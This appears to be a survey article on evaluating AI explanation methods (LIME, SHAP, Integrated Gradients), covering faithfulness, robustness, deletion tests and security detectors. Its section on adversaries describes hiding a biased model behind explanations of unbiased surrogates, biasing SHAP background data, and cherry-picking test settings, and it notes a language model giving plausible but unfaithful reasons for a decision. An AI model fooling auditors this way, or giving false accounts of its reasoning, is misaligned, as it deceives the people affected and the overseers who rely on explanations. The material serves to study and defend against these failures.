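# Measuring whether AI explanations are faithful, robust and usable in adversarial settings

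## What is being measured, and who might want to distort it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. The field exists because many models, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs from millions of learned parameters, and people can't find the reason for an output by reading those parameters directly. An explanation can be a set of scores for the input features, a selection of words from the input, a heatmap laid over an image, or a written account. Many explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains a model that has already been trained. One such procedure can serve many models, but its explanation may not match how the model produced its output.

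In a made-up example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model turns an applicant's income, existing debts, missed payments and postcode into a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. The average applicant scores 0.60. One applicant scores 0.35, so the bank refuses the loan. A feature attribution divides the difference from the average, −0.25, among the features, for example −0.15 for debts, −0.10 for missed payments, −0.05 for income and +0.05 for the postcode. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) also uses a rejected loan application, as an example of local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for one decision. Global interpretability concerns the patterns in a model's behaviour as a whole.

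### Where the scores come from

Three methods for computing such scores come up again and again in research on evaluation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of the application with some features switched off at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the scores that come back, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

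$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the bank's model, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which features the copy kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the real application $x$ grows. Somebody has to choose the width $\sigma$, and also how many features the formula may use.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The method reveals the applicant's features one at a time, notes how far the expected score moves as each feature arrives, and averages these movements over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $F$ is the set of all features, then feature $i$ receives

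$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The scores always add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the case being explained. Four features have only 16 subsets to check, but forty have about a trillion, so in practice programs approximate the scores.

Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. The method, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

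$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ now stands for the network. These scores also add up, in this case to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline.

The methods can disagree even when each follows its formula exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example, adapted here to a loan. Suppose the score is the smaller of two ratings, one for income and one for savings. Both ratings are 0 at the baseline, and the applicant has 1 for income and 3 for savings, so the score rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to applicant. Income is always the smaller rating along that line, so only income changes the score, and it gets the whole 1 while savings get nothing. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the ratings can be raised. If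 income goes up first, the score stays at 0 until savings rise, so savings get the credit. In the other order, income gets it, so the average is one half each. The applicant would therefore learn from Integrated Gradients that savings were irrelevant, and from the Shapley calculation that they mattered as much as income. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

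Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements of this kind to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, what path to follow between the two, how wide a neighbourhood to sample, and what quantity to pass back through the layers of a network. The first choice, for example, matters when a program tests what the bank's model does without knowing somebody's income. The program can fill the gap with the income of a random applicant, or with an income typical of people who have the same debts and postcode. The two methods give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, and income and postcode surely are not. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations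 of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. A disagreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either has failed, and a list of scores is incomplete without the settings used to produce it.

### Faithful, robust, usable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose the bank's model marked the applicant down mainly for the postcode, but the explanation lists debts and missed payments. A loan officer would probably accept this explanation, since it gives the reasons a loan officer would have given. It is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that listed the postcode first would be faithful, but it would look odd, perhaps scandalous.

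Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness cannot use people's opinions of an explanation as evidence, because anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

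Perfect faithfulness is too strict a standard for explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful, and they settle for accuracy near one input. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, so that a method might count as faithful enough for one task or region of inputs but not for another.

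Robustness is how little an explanation changes under a small or deliberate alteration that should not change it. If the applicant reports ten pounds more income and the score barely moves, the main reason for the refusal should not change from debts to postcode. But if the model has a hard cut-off at an income of £30,000, a faithful explanation has to change when an applicant crosses it. Robustness alone does not make an explanation useful, since a program that prints "existing debts" for every applicant is perfectly robust but uninformative. Run-to-run stability is a narrower property, the similarity of explanations when the same method runs twice on the same input. LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs can differ, although Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to this sampling noise.

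Usability is how much an explanation helps a person do a task. The applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, the loan officer wants to catch mistaken refusals, and an auditor wants to find discrimination. An accurate list of 400 scores would be faithful but of little use to any of them.

An explanation can also be false and still help users, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. They imagine a text model whose explanations highlight words in the input. The highlights fall on random content words when the model is right and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The case is deliberately extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks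 and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect. Better decisions by users are therefore evidence only of usability.

### Four possible adversaries

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) proposes treating plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, to check that somebody has understood, to assign blame, to justify themselves and to persuade. A bank that has just refused a loan has an obvious interest in the last two. Such interests make the setting adversarial, because somebody gains if the explanation, or the test of it, misleads.

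The adversary with the least access is an outsider who can alter only the inputs. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a computer security survey of attacks on explanations, call this input manipulation and note that researchers have studied it more than any other capability. The outsider usually has to keep the change small, for instance within some limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance between the original and the altered input. Within that limit, the outsider can aim to change the explanation but keep the prediction, change both, or change the prediction but keep the explanation. The third aim hides the tampering, so it would suit a dishonest loan broker, who could adjust a few figures to turn a refusal into an approval while the explanation on the loan officer's screen looks the same as before.

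A supplier can also alter the model's parameters, or build a different model, to produce the explanations it wants. Noppel and Wressnegger call this model manipulation. To keep customers from noticing, the supplier must make the manipulated model about as accurate as an unmanipulated one, or make it give the same predictions on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bank that tests the purchased model only for accuracy will not detect the manipulation.

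The supplier may also control the program that computes the explanations, which leaves the whole system open to manipulation. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a version of this that fits the loan case. The supplier uses a biased model for the decisions and also trains a set of unbiased surrogate models. For each applicant, the system picks the surrogate whose prediction is closest to the real one and explains that surrogate instead. The postcode never appears among the reasons because the surrogate does not use it. Comparing predictions does not reveal the switch either, because the original model still makes all of them.

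Some attacks change the data but not the model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews over 50 papers and sorts ten common attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both. In one of these attacks, the attacker biases the sample of data used to compute the explanation. SHAP programs often fill in "absent" features from a sample of other applicants. If everyone in that sample shares the refused applicant's postcode, the postcode gets a score of exactly zero, however the model uses it.

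An evaluator can mislead through the choice of test settings alone, without changing the model, the input or the explanation. In their position paper *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn that people can adjust these settings until the test gives the outcome they want, even unintentionally. The deletion test, for example, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how the model's score changes. To remove a loan applicant's "existing debts", the evaluator could set them to zero, which makes the applicant look excellent, or to the average, which makes the applicant look ordinary. The evaluator also decides how many features to remove at a time, in which order, and how to combine the results into one number. Each decision may be defensible, but a researcher who favours one method, or a vendor who must satisfy a regulator, can try many combinations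 and report only the most favourable.

The remaining adversary is the model itself, when it writes out its own reasons. Sun (2026) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process behind the decision. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce what people would write, and Jacovi and Goldberg observe that nothing in this procedure guarantees faithfulness. A language model at the bank might write that the applicant's debts are high for the income, when the applicant's surname tipped the answer. The model is an adversary only in a loose sense, since no one need have intended to mislead, but the applicant is still misled and sets about paying off debts.

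### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels by whether people take part and what they do. Many later surveys use the same scheme.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as the result of a deletion test or the number of features in the explanation. These tests are cheap and quick. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the property is a meaningful proxy, when a method is immature, or when testing on people would be unethical.

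Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task, so researchers can recruit lay volunteers instead of loan officers. Volunteers might see two explanations and pick the better one. They might instead see an application with its explanation and predict the model's decision, which is called forward simulation, or say what the applicant would need to change to get a different decision. Picking the better explanation measures plausibility. Forward simulation has a right answer, the model's own output, so Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the ways to check an explanation against a model, despite their objection to human judgement.

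Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task, with the people who normally do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim would like to see test collections that include a set of loan cases involving discrimination, in which the system's outputs have to help a lawyer. They also ask that explanations be compared with those a human expert has written for the same purpose, which is a demanding standard. This level gives the strongest evidence that an explanation is usable, but it cannot replace the functional tests, as the punctuation example shows. Doshi-Velez and Kim want results at each level to inform the others, so that researchers learn which simpler tests predict success on which real tasks.

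### Why evaluation is underdeveloped

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of existing measures in *Unifying VXAI*, where VXAI stands for the evaluation of explainable AI. They included only tests that don't involve people. They reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a new measure or a variant of one. They found more than 400 measures in these papers and sorted them into 41 groups.

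Explanations are hard to check because there is usually no ground truth. To compare an explanation with the correct one, somebody has to know how the model really reached its output, and usually nobody does. If an explanation ranks postcode as the top factor for a refused applicant, either the model discriminates or the explanation is wrong, and the explanation alone isn't enough to tell which. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem in 2017. Every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors from the altered data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

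Researchers can get around this by building a model or a dataset with a known rule. Tests against datasets with a reference answer form the largest group in the VXAI review, with 119 publications, but the reference answer is often what human annotators marked as important. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that such tests tend to measure plausibility. An accurate explanation of a model that works in an unusual way will therefore score badly.

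Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Jacovi and Goldberg found papers discussing faithfulness, or something close to it, under the names of fidelity, accountability, trustworthiness, transparency and robustness. Noppel and Wressnegger wrote out the formal definitions behind various papers on robustness and found the same phrase used for different requirements. For example, "attributional robustness" can mean that the change in an explanation stays in proportion to the change in the input, or only that explanations stay similar for nearby inputs of the same predicted class. Two papers can therefore report success under the same name without their results being comparable.

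They may well have used different measures, too. Of the 41 groups of measures in the VXAI review, 21 deal wholly or partly with faithfulness. Half of the 41 groups rest on five publications or fewer, and eight rest on one. These counts include only publications that proposed a measure, not those that later used it, so a group with one publication may still be widely used. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good result, and Dembinsky and colleagues find no agreement on when to use each measure or how to combine several into one score.

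Studies with people could show which of these measures matter, but they need time, money, volunteers and often the approval of an ethics board. Application-grounded studies also need busy professionals. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reports that researchers in that area rarely run such studies because each takes a long time and is specific to one application.

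Attacks get the least attention. Only two of the 41 groups are wholly about them. One measures how well explanations withstand deliberately altered inputs, and the other measures how well they withstand altered models. They draw on ten and four publications respectively, together just under 4% of the 362. A few other groups touch on the subject, including one with a test that inserts distracting phrases into a text and counts how often they appear in the explanation. The review's last database search was in January 2025, so newer proposals are missing. But Baniecki and Biecek had already found over 50 papers on attacks and defences two years earlier, which suggests that researchers have been quicker to attack explanations than to develop standard measures of how well they withstand attack. Coverage of the four adversaries is also uneven. For written explanations, Dembinsky and colleagues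 found published uses of only two of the 41 groups. The two groups about attacks are based on the assumption that the explanation and the decision come from the same model, so neither would detect a supplier who explains a surrogate.

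## Explaining malware detectors: six criteria from computer security

Someone who writes a malicious app wants the detector to pass it or, failing that, wants the analyst who investigates the alert to look in the wrong place. Explanations in computer security therefore have to work even when someone is trying to sabotage them. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, proposed six criteria for such explanations and used them to compare six explanation methods on four neural networks. The networks, with four to six layers each, are tiny by present standards and the rankings are dated, but the criteria have lasted better. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, notes that a later evaluation, E-XAI, applied the same six criteria to three collections of network traffic.

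### Four detectors and six explanation methods

Two of the networks, Drebin+ and DAMD, look for Android malware. Drebin+ uses a list of facts about an app, such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses in its code. DAMD uses the app's raw instructions, which can number more than half a million. Mimicus+ separates malicious PDF files from harmless ones using 135 features, such as the number of fonts or JavaScript elements. VulDeePecker searches C and C++ code for vulnerabilities, 50 tokens at a time. The four networks' accuracy on test data ranged from 91% to 99%.

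Gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need the network's parameters. Gradients, which is simpler than Integrated Gradients, scores each feature by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it. LRP passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the units so that the total stays the same. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only need to query the model. LEMNA, a relative of LIME built for security, fits a mixture of several linear formulas, while LIME fits one.

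If all six gave much the same answer, an analyst could use any of them. Warnecke and colleagues checked this with the top-$k$ overlap. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of $k$ features that methods $i$ and $j$ rank highest, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{k},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. They used $k=10$, or 50 for the long inputs of DAMD, and found that the methods differed considerably. One piece of code in the VulDeePecker data, for example, copies 100 characters into a space for 50. Integrated Gradients highlights the call that fills the source text (`wmemset`) as a reason for the alarm. LIME highlights the call that copies it (`memmove`) and counts `wmemset` as evidence *against* a vulnerability. An analyst might find either story believable, so something other than plausibility has to decide between them.

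### Accuracy and sparsity

Descriptive accuracy, the first criterion, is a deletion test. If $x^{(-k)}$ stands for the input $x$ without the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest, the result is the score that the network $f$ still gives to its original prediction $c$:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x)=f_c\bigl(x^{(-k)}\bigr).$$

Repeating this for increasing $k$ gives a curve. If the explanation has found the features that the network relies on, the curve should drop steeply, so a smaller area under it is better. How features are removed depends on the detector. Warnecke and colleagues set features to zero for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replaced instructions with one that does nothing for DAMD, and replaced tokens with vectors of zeros for VulDeePecker. The areas were as follows.

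| Method | DAMD | Drebin+ | VulDeePecker | Mimicus+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.499 | 0.446 | 0.574 | 0.206 |
| LRP | 0.504 | 0.474 | 0.625 | 0.213 |
| Gradients | 0.858 | 0.472 | 0.856 | 0.213 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.580 | 0.571 | 0.257 |
| LEMNA | 0.983 | 0.656 | 0.764 | 0.405 |
| SHAP | 0.966 | 0.891 | 0.869 | 0.565 |

Integrated Gradients has the smallest area on three detectors, but LIME's is slightly smaller on VulDeePecker. The gap is widest on DAMD, where deleting the instructions that LIME selected barely changed the score. This is unsurprising, because LIME had 500 altered copies of each app to learn from, and the inputs contained up to half a million instructions.

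The second criterion, descriptive sparsity, reflects the fact that an analyst can look at only so many features. After scaling the scores to lie between −1 and 1, the evaluator draws a normalised histogram $h$ of them and computes the "mass around zero",

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r)=\int_{-r}^{r}h(x)\,dx ,$$

which is the share of features whose scores lie within $r$ of zero. A sparse explanation has most of its scores there, so the curve rises early and the area under it is large. The practical difference can be enormous. For one malicious app in the DAMD data, LRP gave 14 instructions a score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions such a score. Sparsity is worth little by itself, though, because an explanation that gives high scores to three meaningless features is also sparse. Warnecke and colleagues insist that a good method must satisfy both criteria.

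### Four criteria for hostile conditions

Completeness means that a method can produce a usable explanation for every possible input. (In attribution theory, the word often refers to a different property, that the scores add up to the change in the output.) Methods that query altered copies of an input, such as LIME and SHAP, can fail this criterion because they need some of the copies to be classified in the opposite class. Warnecke and colleagues found that about 5% of the copies can be enough. Because a few features make an app malicious and a great many can make it look harmless, switching features off soon makes malware look harmless but almost never turns a harmless app into malware. For one harmless app, SHAP returned a score of zero for every feature. By the 5% standard, 66% of the Drebin+ samples and 45% of the DAMD samples had too few copies in the opposite class, compared with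 7% for VulDeePecker. The average over the four detectors is 33% in the study's table but 29% in its text. An attacker who knows this could look for inputs that produce empty explanations.

To measure run-to-run stability, Warnecke and colleagues explained the same inputs three times and computed the top-$k$ overlap between runs. The three methods that use the network's parameters involve no randomness, so they scored exactly 1. None of the others reached 0.5 on any detector. On DAMD, two LIME runs shared on average 2 of their top 50 instructions, and two SHAP runs shared fewer than one.

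Efficiency means that producing the explanation doesn't delay the analyst's normal work. The study sets no limit in seconds, since that depends on the job, but it gives an example of failure in which LEMNA took about an hour to explain the largest app in the DAMD data. LEMNA averaged over eleven minutes per app on that detector, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LRP.

The sixth criterion, robustness, requires that no adversarial change to the input can separate the explanation from the prediction. It matters most when there is an attacker, but it is the only criterion that Warnecke and colleagues did not test on any of their four detectors. They instead reviewed three published attacks and concluded that none of the six methods is robust, which is a reasonable judgement about the literature of 2019. They also had doubts about how well the attacks would carry over to malware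 detectors. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount, but an app either requests a permission or does not, and changing an instruction may break the program.

Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP, with LIME as the fallback for people who can only query the model. For the same situation, they also tried training a copy of the detector on its answers and explaining the copy. About 70% of the copy's ten highest-ranked features matched the original's for Drebin+, and about 55% for Mimicus+. These matches were closer than those from the query-based methods, but roughly a third to a half of the copy's top features were still not among the original's.

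The explanations revealed real weaknesses. Mimicus+ relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements, which appear in 88% of the malicious PDFs and about 6% of the harmless ones, so an attacker could try to evade it by hiding or avoiding JavaScript. It also used the number of boxes in US letter format, which has no evident connection with security. An analyst who judged explanations by how sensible they look would have rejected this one, even though it had probably exposed a fault in the training data.

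None of the six criteria involves asking an analyst to use an explanation. Sparsity and speed are surely necessary for usability, but the study does not show that they are enough. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, reviewed more than 300 papers and found user studies in only 14% of cases. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, asked security experts about explanations from several popular methods and concluded that usability was very poor. As in the 2019 study, their measurements also showed that methods that work back through the network, such as Integrated Gradients, were better than LIME and SHAP at finding the relevant features.

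### Importance or strangeness?

The case for Integrated Gradients rests largely on the deletion test, which is flawed. Setting 50 of an app's features to zero may produce an app that no programmer would write, such as one that contacts web addresses without permission to use the internet. The training data contained nothing like it, so if the score falls, the deleted features may have been important, or the network may be responding erratically to an out-of-distribution input.

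The insertion test instead starts from a blank input and adds features in order of importance. A good explanation makes the score rise quickly, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Another variant deletes the least important features first and checks that the score holds up. For text, the corresponding measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. None of these avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs, and the insertion test starts with the least realistic ones.

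Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

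The problem remains when an evaluator compares explanation methods using the same number of deletions, because different methods delete different patterns, and some patterns are stranger than others. Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features on top. Under plain deletion, accuracy soon fell, so this ranking appeared to have found informative features.

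Text classifiers can also respond oddly when words are masked. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) mask the words of a phrase from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", in order of importance. The classifier is initially 99% confident that the review is positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers its confidence to 72%, but masking two more words raises it to 95%, with only "words" left. The prediction never changes. A common measure counts how many words the evaluator must mask to flip the prediction, so this explanation would get the worst possible score even though it found the right words.

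Crothers and colleagues also compared two classifiers of abusive comments that were about equally accurate. One scored 30.4 for faithfulness and the other 11.8, because the second classifier's prediction never flipped for 86% of the comments as words were deleted. Most of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a polite comment seldom makes it abusive. The same must apply to malware detectors, since the completeness results showed that deleting features from a harmless app seldom turns it into malware. The app's deletion curve may therefore stay high however good the explanation is. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores can compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models. On that view, we can compare the rows of the table above within a column, but we can't tell from Mimicus+'s lower numbers whether it is easier or harder to explain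 than DAMD.

### Retraining on damaged data

Researchers have proposed three main repairs. One, from Hooker and colleagues, is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The evaluator computes an explanation for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. The evaluator then repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. Because each network is trained on damaged images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information. On the artificial dataset, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy for the worst ranking until all 12 useless features had been removed.

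On three large image collections, plain Gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did far better. On the malware detectors, however, Integrated Gradients had the best average score for accuracy, so either the method suits malware better than photographs, or the two tests measure different things, or both.

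ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 damaged datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. ROAR also tests retrained networks rather than the one being explained, which matters most when features duplicate each other. If a PDF detector relies on one count of JavaScript elements and the evaluator removes it, a retrained detector can switch to another count that carries nearly the same information. Accuracy then stays up, and a correct explanation looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last duplicate is removed, but a test at only five levels of damage can easily miss where the drop happens.

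### Hiding the gaps

A subtler fault in ROAR is that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the evaluator blanks it out, but a retrained network can still answer by locating the blank. Accuracy does not fall, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens with real pictures. They trained a network on nothing but the masks, the black-and-white maps of which pixels an explanation had selected. It identified the class of the hidden image almost 80% of the time, against 85% for a network that saw the full images. They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you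 about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the evaluator has filled the holes, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+\bigl[I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')\bigr].$$

The left side governs the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the surviving pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The bracket is the information about the class that leaks from the mask. When every hole has the same flat colour, a network can locate the holes exactly, so the last term vanishes and all the mask's information about the class counts towards the result. If the holes are hard to spot, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel.

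Their method, remove-and-debias or ROAD, therefore fills the holes as inconspicuously as possible. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}),$$

solves these equations for all the missing pixels at once, and adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the pattern. Rong and colleagues then ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. With flat-colour filling the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so the order of deletion decided which method won. With the new filling the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also stopped making much difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out. Testing one explanation method took 33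 seconds instead of the 3,903 that ROAR needed.

A correlation of 0.61 still leaves plenty of disagreement. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found a fault that ROAD shares with ROAR. They blurred finished heatmaps, which cannot add information about the model because blurring doesn't use it. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the improvements were small. This seems to happen because a blurred heatmap selects solid patches, which hide more of an object than the same number of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Song and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon these tests, but they advise reporting the smoothness of the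 heatmaps alongside the scores.

### Getting the model used to gaps

F-Fidelity, by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, changes the model only a little and without reference to any explanation. The evaluator copies the model and trains the copy a bit further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole. Because the gaps are random, they give away nothing about the class, and one copy serves for every explanation method. The evaluator then takes the $s$ features that an explanation ranks highest and removes a random selection of them, never more than the share $\beta$ that the copy has learned to tolerate. After $N$ such draws for each of $n$ inputs, the score is

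$$\mathrm{FFid}^+=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\mathbb 1\bigl(f^r(x_i)=y_i\bigr)-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\bigl(f^r(\chi_k(x_i))=y_i\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $f^r$ is the further-trained copy, $y_i$ is the correct label, $\chi_k(x_i)$ is the input after the $k$-th random removal, and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. It is the accuracy lost by removing supposedly important features, so higher is better. A companion score removes features from the rest of the input and should stay low.

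Zheng and colleagues checked F-Fidelity by adding more and more random noise to a decent explanation. More noise makes an explanation worse, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. For one popular heatmap method on small photographs, plain deletion and ROAR nearly reversed that ranking, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.99 on a scale where −1 is perfect and +1 is a complete reversal. F-Fidelity did much better, scoring −0.60 on those photographs and −1.00 on a second image collection.

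For text, plain deletion already ranked the explanations correctly, and Zheng and colleagues recommend this simpler measure wherever a model copes well with missing features. They suggest checking this first by randomly masking more and more of the input and measuring the model's accuracy. This is consistent with the film review example, because plain deletion can correctly rank several explanations of one text model and still give misleading comparisons between models.

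F-Fidelity still tests a modified copy rather than the model in use, and someone has to choose $\beta$. It also requires training data and access to the parameters, which an outside auditor may not get. The noise experiment covers only one kind of bad explanation. Random noise scatters the selected pixels, but a misleading explanation might be neat and smooth. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) avoids testing a modified copy by including random masking in the fine-tuning of the language model that will be deployed. This did not reduce performance on any of the paper's 16 datasets, but it only helps if the developer agrees to it before deployment.

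### Network intrusion detection in 2025 and 2026

Malware researchers cannot use these repairs directly, because ROAD fills a gap from neighbouring pixels and an app's permissions have no neighbours. Recent work on intrusion detectors, which label network traffic as normal or as an attack, uses the rules of the domain instead. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) point out that explanation methods test detectors on traffic that cannot exist, such as a connection whose average packet is smaller than its smallest one, or one with flags from a protocol it does not use. They wrote versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT that take account of such rules. The new LIME, for instance, repairs every altered copy before querying the model.

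Ordinary LIME had looked perfectly stable from run to run, with an overlap of 1, in 6 of 12 combinations of detector and dataset. The rule-abiding version averaged 0.575 in the same six. Faithfulness, measured as the correlation between a feature's score and the effect of replacing that feature with its average value, changed sign for LIME in 5 of the 12. Averaged over the four neural-network detectors, LIME's faithfulness fell from 0.28 to −0.07, and Integrated Gradients dropped from second place to third, behind DeepLIFT. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair together, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

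SHAP came first under both sets of rules, scoring 0.63 and 0.62, after coming last for accuracy in the malware study. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) similarly reports that, in tests on 2,000 alerts, DeepLIFT was more faithful than SHAP, and SHAP more faithful than Integrated Gradients. These studies used different data, models and measures, so they do not refute the 2019 advice, but they show that it is unsafe to choose an explanation method for a new detector based on an old ranking.

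Other studies report weaker results for SHAP. *Extending XReason* (2025) compares SHAP and LIME with formal explanations, which use logic to find a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. The average rank correlation with the formal explanations was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. Part of the disagreement comes from a difference in format, because a formal explanation only divides features into those inside the set and those outside, whereas SHAP and LIME give each feature its own rank. But that difference is unlikely to explain individual correlations as low as −0.70. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) also favours a logic-based method, and reports that SHAP sometimes failed to highlight features critical to security.

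The 5G study calls an explanation method stable if it gives similar explanations for different attacks of the same type, whereas Warnecke and colleagues measured stability from run to run. Tolay's study uses the word for something closer to robustness. It makes small changes to the traffic, keeps only those that leave the predicted class the same and move the detector's confidence by no more than 0.05, and compares the explanations. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the most stable explanations overall. XGBoost, which adds up trees that correct each other's errors, was the better detector overall, but its top features changed more. The same SHAP algorithm took 701 seconds to explain 5,000 predictions from the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, so a running time is hard to interpret unless the report also names the model.

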